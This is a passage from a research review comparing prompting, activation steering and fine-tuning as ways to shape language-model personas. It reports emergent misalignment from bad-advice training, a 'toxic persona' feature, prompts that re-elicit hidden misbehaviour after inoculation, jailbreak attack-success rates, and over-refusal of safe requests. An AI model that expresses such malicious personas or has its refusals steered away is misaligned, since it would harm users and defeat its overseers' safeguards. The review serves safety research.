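The vector w and the number c determine how strongly to steer at each activation h. Training adjusts w, c and v until the steered activations resemble those that the prompt produces. The researchers also trained constant vectors the same way, which shows how much adjusting the strength at each token adds.

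The table gives average trait expression, on a scale of 0 to 100, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers set each steering method's strength so that its responses were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
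| Token-dependent steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At one layer, token-dependent steering closed 61% to 71% of the gap between an ordinary steering vector and prompting. At all layers, it exceeded prompting slightly in both Llama models and clearly in Qwen.

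Constant vectors did almost as well when the researchers applied them at every layer, although the shifts a prompt produces are far from constant. Later layers seem to redistribute the steering to the tokens where it matters. Adding these vectors is also close to editing the model's biases, so a small weight edit could probably express a persona about as strongly as a prompt.

The method worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing a particular number of sections. In Gemma-2-9B, its best version followed 71.9% of them, while prompting followed 85.7%. Some of these instructions include a number, which a single vector for "sections" can't supply. A persona prompt with specific facts or rules might be equally hard to imitate.

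Heyman and Vandeputte did not test refusal. A vector that imitates a prompt on harmless questions may behave differently on harmful ones, where safety training also affects the response. Their method would still be a good way to test the reversed persona rankings that Li and colleagues found in Llama. If a vector trained to imitate the conscientious prompt left refusal intact, the reversal would come from how Li and colleagues built their vectors rather than from steering itself.

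### Tracing fine-tuning in the activations

Steering can also help explain what fine-tuning has done to a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. The researchers steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

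The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, also activates on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a character. This is good evidence that the three methods can act on the same part of a model.

Two methods can act on the same feature and still produce different behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering with other features did, but steering with a single feature never reproduced a fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. A steering test can therefore show that a feature matters without predicting everything a fine-tuned model will do.

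The feature gave an earlier warning of misalignment than the models' answers did. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Measurable misalignment appeared in the health-advice models when 25% of the data was bad and in the code models at 75%.

These misalignment scores count how many responses to 44 questions show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. They are not refusal rates, and some of the questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, contain nothing for it to refuse.

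The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. This version scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, mostly because of a few narrow problems, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Refusal training therefore gave GPT-4o little protection against this change of character. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

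### Bringing back the assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features of the model's usual character. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is most active where an assistant response begins. Steering the misaligned models back along this "assistant persona" feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of them, with less than 1% of responses incoherent.

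Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models did little harm when OpenAI steered the original model away from them. A developer who tested only the original model might dismiss such a feature as unimportant, even though restoring it would repair a fine-tuned model.

OpenAI suggests that learning any new persona may involve suppressing the default one. If refusal belongs mainly to the default assistant, this suppression could explain why Li and colleagues weakened refusal in Llama whether they steered a trait up or down. But OpenAI studied only misaligned models and did not test the idea on ordinary personas.

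Further training can repair the models too. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though that data was unrelated to code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue from the original training can bring back misbehaviour that ordinary tests no longer detect.

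Nor would a repaired character guarantee repaired refusal, since the two came apart in Tang and colleagues' preventative-steering experiment.

### A prompt that keeps a trait out of the weights

A prompt that strongly brings out a trait can reduce how much of that trait a model learns during fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting, which Dubiński and colleagues used on their Hitler data, relies on this effect by asking for the trait in the training prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on several traits in *Inoculation Prompting*.

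The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, it learned Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns less from text it already expects. In standard fine-tuning, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to

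1 − p

If a prompt raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Training then changes the weights less because the prompt already supplies the trait. This is a simplification, since the effect on each weight also depends on the rest of the network.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. During later training, telling the model it was Bob kept it from speaking Spanish by default almost as well as asking for Spanish directly did. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect, which the researchers couldn't explain.

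The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A one-sentence prompt describing a malicious assistant greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks or on odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. The meaning of the prompt mattered, because a prompt of similar length and wording that did not mention the flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment.

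How strongly a prompt elicits a persona is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the persona will end up in the weights, because that depends on whether the prompt was present during training. If a company fine-tunes a model to play a game villain and includes the villain's description in every training example, the model may behave fairly normally without that description. If the company leaves the description out of training, the model may act more like the villain by default. Tan and colleagues did not test this with ordinary role-play personas.

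### Which prompts bring the trait back?

Inoculation often leaves a trait in the model, where a prompt can still bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, even though it describes the opposite of the bad behaviour.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would bring back misaligned behavior after inoculation prompting. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, with a prompt describing a malicious assistant in every example. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate rose to 48.1%. Some of that rise may come from the prompt's description of a malicious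 character.

For each new prompt t, the researchers measured how close it brought the model to its internal state during training:

s(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ cos(h(q, t), μ)

h(q, t) is the activation for question q just before the response begins, μ is the average activation over the training examples, and |Q| is the number of questions. A score near 1 means the prompt puts the model in nearly the same state as the training prompt did. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly prompts brought the behaviour back. "Text" is the similarity in meaning between the new prompt and the training prompt, measured by a separate language model.

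| Behaviour | Model | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activations were a better predictor than similarity in meaning in every case. For capital letters, similarity in meaning was slightly misleading, perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals is about the same subject as one that asks for them.

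This is some of the clearest evidence connecting all three methods, since it uses activations to predict how a prompt will affect a fine-tuned model. It also suggests a way to choose test prompts for a weight-edited persona without generating any responses, though the tester needs access to the activations and the training examples to calculate s(t). The results are correlations from one model family, and Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour.

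*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar leaks with an invented token that marks unwanted behaviour. On questions similar to the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and between 0.38 and 0.51 with three cues in the prompt. Negating the training prompt or replacing the invented token with an English synonym often brought the behaviour back, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

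The choice of training prompt also matters. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on their Hitler data without inoculation, the models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Training with a prompt about role-playing an unexpected character reduced this to 6%, and training with one that asked for the answer of a well-known 20th-century person reduced it to 2%. But some test prompts raised the 2% rate to 13%. Some of these did not make the model identify as Hitler more often, so a tester who checked only whether the character had returned would have missed them.

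### Does a result carry over to another model?

The same persona method can affect two models differently, and this may be partly because of how each model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) took the base versions of three models and gave each one three kinds of safety training. The first had the model imitate good responses. The second added written reasoning about whether a request was safe. The third, preference training, taught the model to favour the better of two responses to the same request.

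The table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT requests, some of them inside jailbreaks, and the rate of false refusals on XSTest's safe requests.

| Model | Measure | Base model | Imitation | Reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False refusals | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
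| Gemma-2-9B | False refusals | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | False refusals | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Learning to refuse by imitation gave the weakest protection in all three models. It also left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role-play and similar jailbreaks, so a prompted persona may be more dangerous in a model trained this way. The researchers connect this weakness to the components that compute refusal in each model, but they show only that the two occur together.

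The comparison between preference training and the other methods is less controlled than the paper claims. The imitation and reasoning versions were trained on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 from a safety dataset. Preference training used 11,179 requests, apparently all from the safety dataset, so its low attack success rates may be partly due to the data.

The type of training also changed the refusal direction. In all three models, the refusal directions of the imitation and preference versions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning version's. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction helps predict how much it weakens refusal. A developer who retrains a model would need to measure that overlap again, even if the persona vector stayed the same.

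Most of the steering experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* pushed models toward refusal. Steering with the same coefficient, at the layers where each version's refusal signal was strongest, lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 points in the reasoning version of Gemma and by 8 points in the imitation version. Two models with the same architecture can therefore respond differently to the same kind of steering.

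Differences between model families were even larger. A steering coefficient of 10 reduced Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from about 30% to 4% or less in all three versions, while Gemma's accuracy stayed stable at coefficients up to 20. This is another reason not to compare Li and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma without checking how strongly steering affected each model.

In one experiment, steering the preference-trained Gemma away from refusal cut its false refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in attack success rate. Some kinds of safety training might therefore make refusal of harmful requests harder to remove by steering. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test personas, and their models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters.

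### Transfer between each pair of methods

| Comparison | What transfers | What fails to transfer | Missing refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and weight edits | A constant vector at every token gives the same refusal rate as the matching bias edit | Steering with one feature does not reproduce all of a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour | Whether a rise in a persona feature during fine-tuning predicts a loss of refusal |
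| Prompting and steering | Vectors trained to imitate a prompt can express a trait about as strongly as the prompt | The order of personas from safest to most dangerous differed between the methods in Llama | Whether a vector that imitates a persona prompt lowers refusal by the same amount |
| Prompting and weight edits | Prompts that recreate the model's internal state during training tend to bring a hidden trait back | A prompt that strongly elicits a trait can reduce how much of it the weights learn | Whether inoculation prevents role-play fine-tuning from weakening refusal |
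| One model and another | Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in both GPT-4.1 and Qwen models | A steering coefficient that is safe for Gemma's general ability can ruin Llama's | Whether the same persona lowers refusal equally after different kinds of safety training |
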